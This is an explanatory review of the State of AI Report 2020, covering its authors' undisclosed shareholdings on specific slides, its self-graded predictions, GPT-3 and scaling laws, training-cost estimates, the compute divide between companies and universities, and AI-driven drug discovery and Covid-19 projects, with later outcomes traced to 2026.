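# The State of AI Report 2020: what it said and how its predictions turned out

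## The report and its authors

The State of AI Report 2020 is a free deck of 177 slides that surveys a year of research, business and politics in artificial intelligence (AI). Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, two investors in London, published it on 1 October 2020 as the third edition of a yearly series they began in 2018. Its five sections cover research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. Hogarth and Benaich (2020) asked readers to treat it as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen". A typical slide has a headline stating a claim, a sentence or two of explanation, and a chart or a few bullet points.

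Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests mainly in young AI and life sciences companies. He has a doctorate in cancer research from Cambridge. Hogarth co-founded and ran Songkick, a concert service. By 2020 he was a visiting professor at University College London and an angel investor, with his own money in more than 60 start-ups. His master's project at Cambridge was a computer vision system for classifying breast cancer biopsies. Both men's earlier work on cancer may help explain how much biology the deck contains.

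They thanked nine outside reviewers. Two worked at companies whose products appear in the deck. Jack Clark was then policy director at OpenAI, which made the language model GPT-3, and Andrej Karpathy ran AI at the carmaker Tesla. The other seven were Charlotte Stix, Jeff Ding, Torsten Reil, Chip Huyen, Nu (Claire) Wang, Rebecca Kagan and Moritz Müller-Freitag. The 2020 edition was the first for which the authors invited companies and research groups to contribute content.

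### Terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training sets these adjustable numbers, called parameters. The program runs on an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, and for a large model it accounts for much of the cost.

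A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. It needs no hand-labelled examples, because the next word of any document is the right answer. A model that predicts well enough can also write, translate, summarise and answer questions. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was the largest that OpenAI had built by 2020. Like most of the language models in the deck, it is a transformer, a network design that relies on a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network computes how relevant every other word in the passage is to it. In "she rowed back to the bank", the word "rowed" should strongly influence how the network represents "bank".

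### How the deck was made

Hogarth and Benaich selected and summarised other people's papers, charts and company figures for the deck. They ran no experiments, and their own calculations were mostly simple. For instance, they estimated that AI companies would raise more than $25 billion in 2020 by taking funding rounds above $15 million from the PitchBook database on 13 August and scaling the total up to a full year.

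The quality of the material therefore varies with its origin. The finding that 92% of top international graduates of American AI doctorates stay to work in the United States came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University (VentureBeat, 2020). A slide about the marketing software company Tinyclues gives an average revenue gain of 40% for its customers without identifying who measured it. Both figures look equally reliable in the slides. The report did question some claims. It commented that an 8,679% one-year increase in miles driven per human intervention, reported by the Chinese company Baidu for its test cars, "sounds too good to be true".

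### The authors' shareholdings

Benaich and Hogarth declared their conflicts of interest on slide 175, after the predictions. Hogarth had invested in six companies that the deck cites: PostEra and LabGenius (drug discovery), Faculty (applied AI), ComplyAdvantage (anti-money-laundering software), Chorus.ai (analysis of sales calls) and Disperse (construction). Benaich and Air Street Capital held shares in eight: Graphcore (AI chips), PolyAI (telephone assistants), Tractable (damage appraisal from photographs), ZOE (nutrition tests and a Covid-19 symptom app), ONI (microscopes), Niantic (augmented-reality games), Secondmind (machine learning) and LabGenius again. The slide does not give the size of any stake.

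Readers can match these names to the slides, but the list comes after 174 of them. At least eleven slides in the research and industry sections name companies on the list, and none mentions the shareholding.

The slide on Graphcore's prices compares eight of the company's M2000 machines, at $259,600, with sixteen of NVIDIA's DGX A100 systems, at $3 million, for training EfficientNet-B4, an image classification model. Hogarth and Benaich gave the ratio, 11.6, as a "12x cost advantage". The comparison was eleven weeks old when the report appeared. Kahn (2020), in *Startup Graphcore takes on Nvidia with latest A.I. chip*, had attributed it to Graphcore's own tests, as described by the company's chief executive, Nigel Toon. The only indication of that source in the slide's text is the word "reported".

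The calculation is based on Graphcore's measurement that eight M2000s trained this one model 16 times as fast as NVIDIA's system. It assumes that a buyer would need sixteen NVIDIA systems to match that speed, and multiplies by the list price. CRN's *Chip Startup Graphcore Takes On Nvidia A100 With New IPU* gave the prices as $32,450 for an M2000 and $199,999 for a DGX A100, so sixteen DGX A100s would cost $3.2 million, a little more than on the slide. The result depends heavily on the measure used. Graphcore also said that eight M2000s had more than three times the "AI compute" of one DGX A100 for about 1.3 times the price, which is a good margin but far less than twelvefold.

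The next two slides covered Google's and NVIDIA's newest chips, for which the authors could draw on MLPerf, a benchmark in which manufacturers train the same models under common rules. Graphcore entered MLPerf in 2021, and its sixteen-chip system trained the image model ResNet-50 more slowly than NVIDIA's eight-chip one. Graphcore then argued that its system compared well on price. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Celebrates a Stunning Loss at MLPerf Training v1.0* rebutted that argument, pointing out that Graphcore had priced the NVIDIA system at $299,999 while servers with the same NVIDIA board sold for $130,000 to $180,000, and that even at $180,000 NVIDIA offered clearly better value.

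This was a later test of a different model, so it does not directly refute the 2020 figure, and Benaich and Hogarth could not have known of it. They had warned that the twelvefold figure left out the cost of moving to a new platform. But they did not tell readers on the relevant slide that the seller had run the test and that one of them owned part of the seller. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in July 2024. Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI* (2024) put the reported price at more than $600 million, compared with a peak valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020.

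### Cars, police and the military

Much of the industry and politics sections covers topics other than language models and biology, including self-driving cars, facial recognition and military AI. Hogarth and Benaich were unimpressed by self-driving cars. Companies drove 42% more autonomous miles in California in 2019 than in 2018, but the total was still only 0.000737% of the miles driven by the state's licensed drivers, or about seven in every million. They also described two men whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. Michael Oliver had tattoos on his arms that the person in the video lacked. Robert Williams spent a night in a cell, according to a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union. The military slides include a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program by the contractor Heron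 Systems beat a human pilot 5–0. They also include an $800 million order from the Department of Defense to the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Hogarth and Benaich added that the real-world effect of military machine learning was "not yet clear".

The 2020 report has no section on AI safety, meaning research into keeping capable systems under control and preventing them from causing serious harm. The term appears in a heading about methods for explaining a model's outputs. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was the first edition with a section on the subject.

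### Grading the predictions of 2019

Each edition ends with the authors' predictions for the next twelve months, which they grade themselves as "Yes", "Sort of" or "No" on a scorecard in the following edition. In 2020 they graded four of the six 2019 predictions "Yes", one "Sort of" and one "No".

| Prediction, as the 2020 scorecard worded it in substance | Grade | Evidence the authors gave |
|---|---|---|
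| New language-processing companies raise $100 million in 12 months | Yes | Eleven named companies, including Gong.io ($200 million) and ASAPP ($185 million) |
| No self-driving company drives more than 15 million miles in 2019 | Yes | Waymo 1.45 million miles, Cruise 831,000, Baidu 108,000 |
| A large company outside the five American technology giants adopts privacy-preserving machine learning | Yes | A drug-discovery consortium with GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis |
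| Universities create undergraduate AI degrees | Yes | First graduates at Carnegie Mellon; new programmes in Singapore and New York; an AI university in Abu Dhabi |
| Google makes a major quantum breakthrough, and five new start-ups form to work on quantum machine learning | Sort of | Google's "quantum supremacy" result of October 2019; only four companies explicitly in the field |
| AI governance becomes a key issue, and a major AI company substantially changes its governance | No | "Business as usual" |

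The scorecard shortened some of the predictions, leaving out words that would have made the grading harder. *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) had predicted a wave of "new start-ups applying the recent breakthroughs from NLP research" (NLP is natural language processing). The 2020 evidence lists the sums raised by eleven companies, but not when they started or which breakthroughs they used. Hogarth had invested in two of them, Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, but the grade does not depend on their $95 million, since the other nine raised $625 million. The privacy prediction had specified a company acting "to beef up their data security and user privacy policy". The drug makers cited as evidence wanted to learn from one another's confidential data without giving it up, which fits data security but has little to do with user privacy policy. Neither grade is absurd, but both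 are generous to Benaich and Hogarth.

### Reception and later editions

The first press coverage largely accepted the report's claims. In *State of AI report*, written for the European technology site Sifted, Thornhill (2020) concluded from it that general-purpose AI was becoming dominated by large companies and the American and Chinese governments, while start-ups could still do well in narrower markets. Benaich told him that Air Street was looking for "niches that can become the next dominant paradigm". Hogarth rejected the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that Europe had already lost.

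VentureBeat led with closed research code and the movement of professors into companies, and described self-driving cars as being in "the Precambrian stages". It also misreported why Benaich and Hogarth expected Chinese and European defence start-ups to raise money, giving the reason as new laws on foreign takeovers instead of American military spending. Both outlets identified Benaich as an investor, and Thornhill called the two men among Britain's most active angel investors in AI. Neither article mentioned that the deck featured companies in which Benaich and Hogarth held shares.

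The series has continued every year since. According to Benaich's *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the series' website, Hogarth co-wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022 and Benaich has been the sole author since 2023. In June 2023 the British government announced Hogarth as chair of its new AI taskforce. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) lists measures he agreed to, which included selling personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) or safety tools for them.

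Benaich has since collected some data of his own, and the 2025 edition included a survey of more than 1,200 people who work with AI. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* dates the ninth edition to 8 October 2026. He has also changed how he discloses investments. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an outside review of the 2025 edition, found that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) named several in the launch essay, including the self-driving company Wayve and the simulation company Odyssey, a few lines before describing new models from both. The website calls the series independent, by which Benaich means that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it.

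## October 2020: GPT-3, training costs and the gap between companies and universities

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, four months before the deck came out, and much of the deck's material on language models (slides 15 to 28) is about GPT-3 or similar models. Hogarth and Benaich argued that larger models performed better but cost far more to train, which favoured a few rich companies. Their claim about performance has held up best. Their cost figures need correcting, and the gap they described between companies and universities is partly a gap among universities.

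### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input. Brown, Mann and colleagues built it to test whether a larger model could take on new tasks without further training (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its parameters. Brown's team instead kept the parameters fixed and put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete.

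GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's quiz questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, a record for systems that could not look anything up. It scored between 34% and 40% on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%. Hogarth and Benaich wrote that such models "obviate the need for task-specific fine-tuning", which goes further than this evidence supports. Brown and colleagues reported that many of GPT-3's results were slightly worse than those of fine-tuned models and a few were better.

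Hogarth and Benaich are more careful about what GPT-3 knew. More than a dozen teams had by then passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tests, so the deck uses a harder test, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where guessing gives 25%. Its confidence in its answers was also a poor guide to their accuracy, as the two differed by up to 24%. Hogarth and Benaich put its average score more than 20 percentage points above chance, but *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) gives an average of 43.9%, which is about 19 points above chance.

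They did not comment on the smaller versions of GPT-3. Those with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored within about a point of chance, which gave no reason to expect 44% at 175 billion. Later models improved quickly. By December 2021 DeepMind's Gopher had reached 81.0% on US foreign policy, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

### The scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would pay off. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss of each. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text: the more probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, the lower its loss. With plenty of data and training time, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

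L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. These laws make progress predictable, but the exponents are so small that halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The deck says more mildly that compute and model size must "increase more rapidly" than performance.

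The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so building GPT-3 was a bet that the trend would continue in a model more than 100 times larger. It did for most of the tasks that Brown's team tried. But the law predicts loss, and scores on a particular test can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly, as happened with the MMLU scores.

The paper was wrong about how to use extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind researchers then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion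 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 300 billion for GPT-3. It beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests and averaged 67.5% on MMLU. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier advice came from extrapolating the early stages of training runs, which favoured large models with short training. Developers now often use far more than Chinchilla's 20 training tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

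Laboratories still rely on loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gave the first theory that predicts the scaling-law exponents for real text, though only where data is the limiting factor. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted numbers, and even the form of the equation, can change with a model's design and size.

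### What GPT-3 cost to train

Slide 17 gives three different estimates of what GPT-3 cost to train. Hogarth and Benaich gave a rule of about $1 per 1,000 parameters, which implies $175 million. They also wrote that GPT-3 "could have cost tens of millions to train" and that experts suggested a budget of $10 million. Two days later, Axios' *The growing inequality of doing AI research* (2020) gave the last figure as "more than $10 million".

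The rule probably comes from estimates for T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) estimated that one training run of T5 cost well above $1.3 million at list prices, and that the whole project, with a few large runs and hundreds of small ones, may have cost $10 million. The project estimate works out at roughly $1 per 1,000 parameters. Using the single-run estimate instead gives 12 cents per 1,000 parameters, or $21 million for GPT-3, which would explain the "tens of millions".

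A better estimate starts from the number of operations. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For GPT-3 this gives

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10^23 operations

and Brown and colleagues reported almost the same number, 3.14 × 10^23. They put T5 at 3.3 × 10^22. At $1.3 million, T5 therefore cost about $39 per 10^18 operations, and at that price GPT-3 would have cost $12 million. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, arrived at $4.6 million for Lambda Labs, a company that rents out chips. That is the price of running one NVIDIA V100 chip for 355 years at about $1.50 an hour, or $15 per 10^18 operations.

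| Basis of the estimate | Cost of GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| $1 per 1,000 parameters | $175 million |
| T5's single-run cost per parameter | $21 million |
| T5's single-run cost per operation | $12 million |
| Unnamed experts, in the deck | $10 million |
| Cheapest rented V100 chips | $4.6 million |

The experts' $10 million is therefore plausible for the final run, but it would not cover staff or the many trial runs. In the estimate for T5, trial runs brought the total to nearly eight times the cost of one run. Even the lower figures are rough. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) lists $4.6 million for GPT-3 beside $1.3 million for T5, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they are based on prices per operation that differ by a factor of 2.7.

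A price per parameter is misleading because it ignores how much data a model learns from and how much of the model each token uses. T5 processed more than three times as many tokens as GPT-3 and needed about 3 trillion operations per parameter, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-3. Chinchilla has 40% of GPT-3's parameters but took nearly twice the compute. The next slide describes a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters, which the rule would price at $600 million. Google trained it in the equivalent of 22 years on a single core of one of its TPU chips, so that price would work out to about $3,100 an hour for each core. The rule fails here because the model is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters on each input. The prediction of a 10-trillion-parameter model at the end of the deck also confuses size with cost.

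Hogarth and Benaich were nevertheless right about the direction of costs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

### Rising costs and rising efficiency

Slides 19 and 22 appear to contradict each other. Both use ImageNet, a test in which a program must name the object in a photograph. Hogarth and Benaich warned on slide 19 that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 1% would cost more than 10^20 dollars without major breakthroughs. On slide 22 they reported that the compute needed to reach a fixed ImageNet result had halved every 16 months since 2012.

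The enormous price comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, in which Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers and fitted curves to the relation between computing power and performance. The price matches a curve on which compute grows with roughly the 14th power of performance. Another of their fits, which measures computation differently, gives the 9th power. That would lower the price to a few million billion dollars, starting from their figure of about $1 million for the best model of the time. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well and put the price at 10^112 dollars. These figures are too far apart to serve as a cost estimate, and Thompson's team did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They wanted to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

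The 16-month figure comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the boom in deep learning. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The factor would be 30 if one counted only the first 62 of AlexNet's 90 passes through the data, by which point the network had almost reached its final accuracy.

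Both findings can be true because one is about repeating an old result and the other is about reaching a new one. AlexNet's standard was also far easier. It was right 79.1% of the time, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Reaching the target of a 1% error rate needs about 10^14 times the compute of the best model in the study. If efficiency at the frontier improved just as fast, halving the compute needed every 16 months, it would take 62 years for the requirement to fall to that model's level. Thompson and colleagues suspected that such gains helped less at the frontier. Progress on ImageNet continued slowly, and Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9.0% in 2022. In *State of AI Report 2020*, a summary on the series' website, Benaich and Hogarth (2020) now explain the difference between the two questions, which they did not do in the deck.

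Efficiency has since improved much faster for language models. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the recent gain at about sixfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold for a halving every 16 months. Compute has grown more slowly than many people assumed. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, or at most about 320 times as many as GPT-3. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, but a reader replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

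In the years before GPT-3, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would use nearly ten million times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser forecast in *AI and Compute* (2022) that such growth could not last. Even so, 10^26 operations at Li's price would cost about $1.5 billion. Chips have become cheaper per operation since 2020, but almost no university department could afford even a tenth of that sum.

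### Closed code and departing professors

Hogarth and Benaich saw unpublished code as a first sign of concentration. Only 15% of AI papers came with the code needed to repeat the work, a share that had barely changed since mid-2016. They noted that companies published code less often than academics, and that the largest companies' code depended on private computing systems. They concluded from this that the centralisation of talent and compute was "a huge problem".

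The figure doesn't support the conclusion. If 85% of papers lacked code, academics must have written many of them, because companies contributed to only about a fifth of the papers at leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. The code OpenAI and DeepMind withheld mattered because of the particular papers it belonged to, and a percentage of all papers doesn't measure that.

Google, DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft hired 52 AI professors from American universities between 2004 and 2018. The number of AI professors leaving for industry each year rose from none in 2004 to 41 in 2018. Carnegie Mellon, Washington and Berkeley together lost 38 over the whole period. These counts include professors who took a company job but kept a university post.

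The data came from the finance economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who also studied how the departures affected students. They compared the losses of AI professors at 69 American universities with the number of graduates who founded AI companies. Graduates were 4% less likely to found an AI company if tenured professors had left four to six years before the students graduated. Departures one to three years before graduation had no such effect. Hogarth and Benaich took this to mean that contact with professors matters, since students could still have studied with those who left later.

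A university in general decline might lose both professors and future founders without one loss causing the other. But the departures had no significant link with the founding of companies outside AI, which a general decline should also have affected. A problem confined to computer science could still explain the pattern. Gofman and Jin published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. In it, they argued that local shocks were unlikely to explain the result and that founders most likely knew less about AI because their teachers had left. Professors do not leave at random, however, so the deck is right to describe the finding as a correlation and the debate as ongoing.

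### The compute divide

Hogarth and Benaich described unequal access to computing power but did not use the phrase "compute divide". The phrase comes from Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), which is dated three weeks after the deck. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) credits them with it.

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and counted how many came from each group of companies and universities. They treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock that affected the ten AI conferences but largely not the other 47. They used trends at the other conferences, and at the AI conferences before 2012, to estimate how many papers each group would have published in AI if deep learning had not taken off.

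| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No significant change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, often by working with them. The number of papers that companies wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, while the number they wrote alone rose by only 8. Companies increased their joint work with the top 50 universities about six times as much as with all those ranked 301 to 500. Mid-ranked universities, which lacked both the computers and the partners, lost the most.

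Two checks supported the result for large companies. As expected, Ahmed and Wahed found no similar effect when they applied the method to software engineering conferences, or when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009. The loss among universities ranked 201 to 300 also held up under a different ranking, but the smaller loss among lower-ranked universities was no longer statistically significant. Ahmed and Wahed did not measure how much computing power any university had. They inferred its role partly from the texts, which showed that large technology companies wrote more about deep learning than universities did. But deep learning also raised the value of private data and of very highly paid experts, and the companies had more of both. The study is therefore good evidence that deep learning widened the gap, but weaker evidence that compute was the main reason.

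Training has since moved further towards companies, which produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Ahmed and Wahed supported a publicly funded "national research cloud" for academics. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a similar resource, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have probably done more to narrow the gap. In April 2020 Sharir and colleagues described the argument for them, which was that large companies could train and publish the models and everyone else could fine-tune them at a much lower cost. OpenAI, however, let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its own service. Other companies, many of them Chinese, have since released the parameters of very large models. A university can study and adapt such a model, but it still cannot afford to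 repeat the training with different data to see what would change.

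## Biology, Covid-19 and AlphaFold, from 2020 to now

Biology and medicine fill about as many of the deck's research slides as language models do. Hogarth and Benaich wrote that biology was experiencing its "AI moment". As evidence, they cited the number of biology papers using AI methods, which had grown by over 50% a year since 2017 and was on course to exceed 21,000 in 2020.

The count is probably too broad. According to the same slide, a quarter of all papers since 2000 were published since 2019. That share is consistent with 50% growth only if researchers published an average of several thousand such papers a year between 2000 and 2016, when few biologists used deep learning. The search may have included many older papers that used routine statistics. A paper count also doesn't measure how many findings held up in a laboratory, let alone in patients, as Benaich and Hogarth now acknowledge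 on the series' website.

Some of the deck's examples had laboratory evidence. One group trained a neural network on data about which molecules stick to three proteins, then used it to pick new compounds. Between 16% and 72% of the picks worked, depending on the protein, compared with about 1% in ordinary screening. Researchers used another network to find halicin, an antibiotic that worked in mice. These were good early results, but most compounds that reach this stage never become medicines.

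### DSP-1181 and the drugs that followed

The deck's most advanced example was DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) from the British company Exscientia and the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma. It activates a receptor for serotonin, a brain chemical that affects mood. Exscientia's software generated tens of millions of possible molecules. According to *AI Tackles OCD*, it also searched scientific papers, patents and toxicology studies to judge the molecules' likely effects. Chemists made and tested only 350 of them, which Hogarth and Benaich put at about 20% of the usual number. MedPath's *Exscientia claims world first as AI created drug enters clinic* gives the usual number as 2,500, so 350 would be 14%.

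The companies said this exploratory research had taken less than 12 months instead of the typical 4.5 years (*Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate*, University of Dundee, 2020). The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe thought the software had probably saved a few months. The companies compared their time with an industry average, but Sumitomo already had long experience with this family of receptors, so a conventional project there might also have been quick.

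The molecule may not have been very new either. CAS, a chemical information service, examined the patents and found that all three molecules claimed in one of them had the same basic shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic approved in 1967. So did 58% of the 38 molecules for which the patent gave test data. Those 38 are 11% of the 350, and the others may have been more varied. CAS still concluded that human chemists would probably have found these molecules by traditional methods.

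DSP-1181 entered a phase 1 trial in Japan in January 2020. Phase 1 is the first stage of human testing and mainly checks a drug's safety and how the body handles it. Two years later, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma stopped development because the drug had failed "to achieve the expected criterion", according to the company's *Q3 FY2021 Earnings Presentation & Call Transcript* (2022). The company did not say what the criterion was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the molecule's design was at fault.

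Other early AI drugs did badly. By late 2023 Exscientia had stopped a trial of its cancer drug EXS-21546, and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI had failed to beat a placebo, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Only 5% to 10% of all drugs that enter human testing win approval, so a few failures are weak evidence against AI. The investor Patrick Malone guessed that AI might raise a drug's chance of approval from 5% to 6% or 7%. Measuring such a small difference reliably would take thousands of drugs. Recursion, an American company that uses images of cells to search for drugs, took over Exscientia in 2024 and dropped several of its own drugs in 2025.

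The most advanced drug from a company that promotes its use of AI is now rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. After 12 weeks, this had risen by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in those on placebo. However, the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

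Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had enrolled the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the large final test before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity, so the trial should show whether the small early gain was real.

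Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, is closer to approval, but the case for calling it an AI drug is weaker. Endpoints News reported that AI's supporters give the technology some credit for the drug, while Nimbus did not market it as AI-designed. In a phase 3 trial reported in Chu's *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on the rival drug Sotyktu. The American regulator is expected to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

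### The Covid-19 projects

Hogarth and Benaich featured three projects that used AI against Covid-19, two of them involving companies from their list of investments, ZOE and PostEra.

ZOE's app asked people to report their health each day, and by October 2020 more than 4 million had done so. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19*, compared the symptoms of users who had tested positive with those of users who had tested negative. Loss of smell or taste was the best predictor. They combined it with other symptoms in a score:

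x = −1.32 − 0.01 × age + 0.44 × sex + 1.75 × loss of smell or taste + 0.31 × persistent cough + 0.49 × severe fatigue + 0.39 × skipped meals

Sex is 1 for men and 0 for women, and each symptom is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The probability of infection is then 1/(1 + e^−x). This formula gives a 40-year-old woman a 15% probability of infection if she has none of the symptoms and 51% if her only symptom is loss of smell. The method is logistic regression, a standard statistical technique much older than deep learning. The score detected 65% of the infected users in a British test group and wrongly flagged 22% of the uninfected ones. Britain was then testing mainly hospital patients and health workers, so the users with test results were not typical of the public.

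The finding about smell was useful. Britain added the symptom to its official list on 18 May 2020, a week after the paper appeared, although ear, nose and throat doctors had warned about it in March. The larger hope on the slide, diagnosis without a physical test, was not realised. The virus changed, and in a later study of app users, Menni and colleagues (2022) found that 53% lost their sense of smell when Delta was dominant but only 17% did under Omicron. A score that relied so heavily on this symptom would have missed many later cases.

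COVID Moonshot was an open project to find a pill that blocks the virus's main protease, an enzyme it needs to copy itself. Anyone could submit a design, and by October 2020 the project had more than 10,000 from 365 contributors. To work out how to make the molecules, PostEra's software used a model trained on known reactions to work backwards from each one to ingredients that chemists can buy. It produced recipes for 2,000 molecules in under 48 hours, which Hogarth and Benaich said would have taken human chemists three to four weeks. The team had tested almost 900 compounds and hoped to show within six months that one worked in animals.

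That took much longer than planned. Boby, Fearon and colleagues published the main results in *Open science discovery of potent noncovalent SARS-CoV-2 main protease inhibitors* (2023), after the project had collected more than 18,000 designs and made 2,400 compounds. By then, none of its compounds had reached human trials, while Pfizer's Paxlovid, which blocks the same enzyme, had been in use for almost two years. But the project published its data as it went along, and the Japanese company Shionogi used some of its protein structures to develop ensitrelvir, which Japan approved for emergency use in 2022. AI made one step of the work much faster, but testing and improving the compounds still took years.

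Recursion's scientists infected human cells with the virus, added existing drugs and photographed the cells through a microscope. A neural network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a drug looked promising if it made the numbers for infected cells more like those for healthy ones. Heiser and colleagues (2020) reported in April that remdesivir did well in this test and hydroxychloroquine did not. Later trial results were largely consistent with these findings. Remdesivir shortened recovery in a large American trial, and in Britain's RECOVERY trial 27% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given only the usual care.

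The slide credits Recursion with "correctly predicting 4 randomized clinical trial results". It does not name the trials or say how many predictions were wrong. Most existing drugs that doctors tried against Covid-19 failed, so anyone who always predicted failure would also have been right quite often. Without the full list of predictions, four correct ones are not strong evidence. Recursion did not develop a Covid-19 drug of its own from the screen.

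### What independent reviews found

Outside these three projects, hundreds of groups built models to diagnose Covid-19 or predict who would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, published in the *BMJ*. In the first version, from April 2020, they rated all 31 models at high risk of bias, meaning that the models would probably perform worse in practice than reported. By early 2021 they had reviewed 232 models and thought that only two were promising enough to test further.

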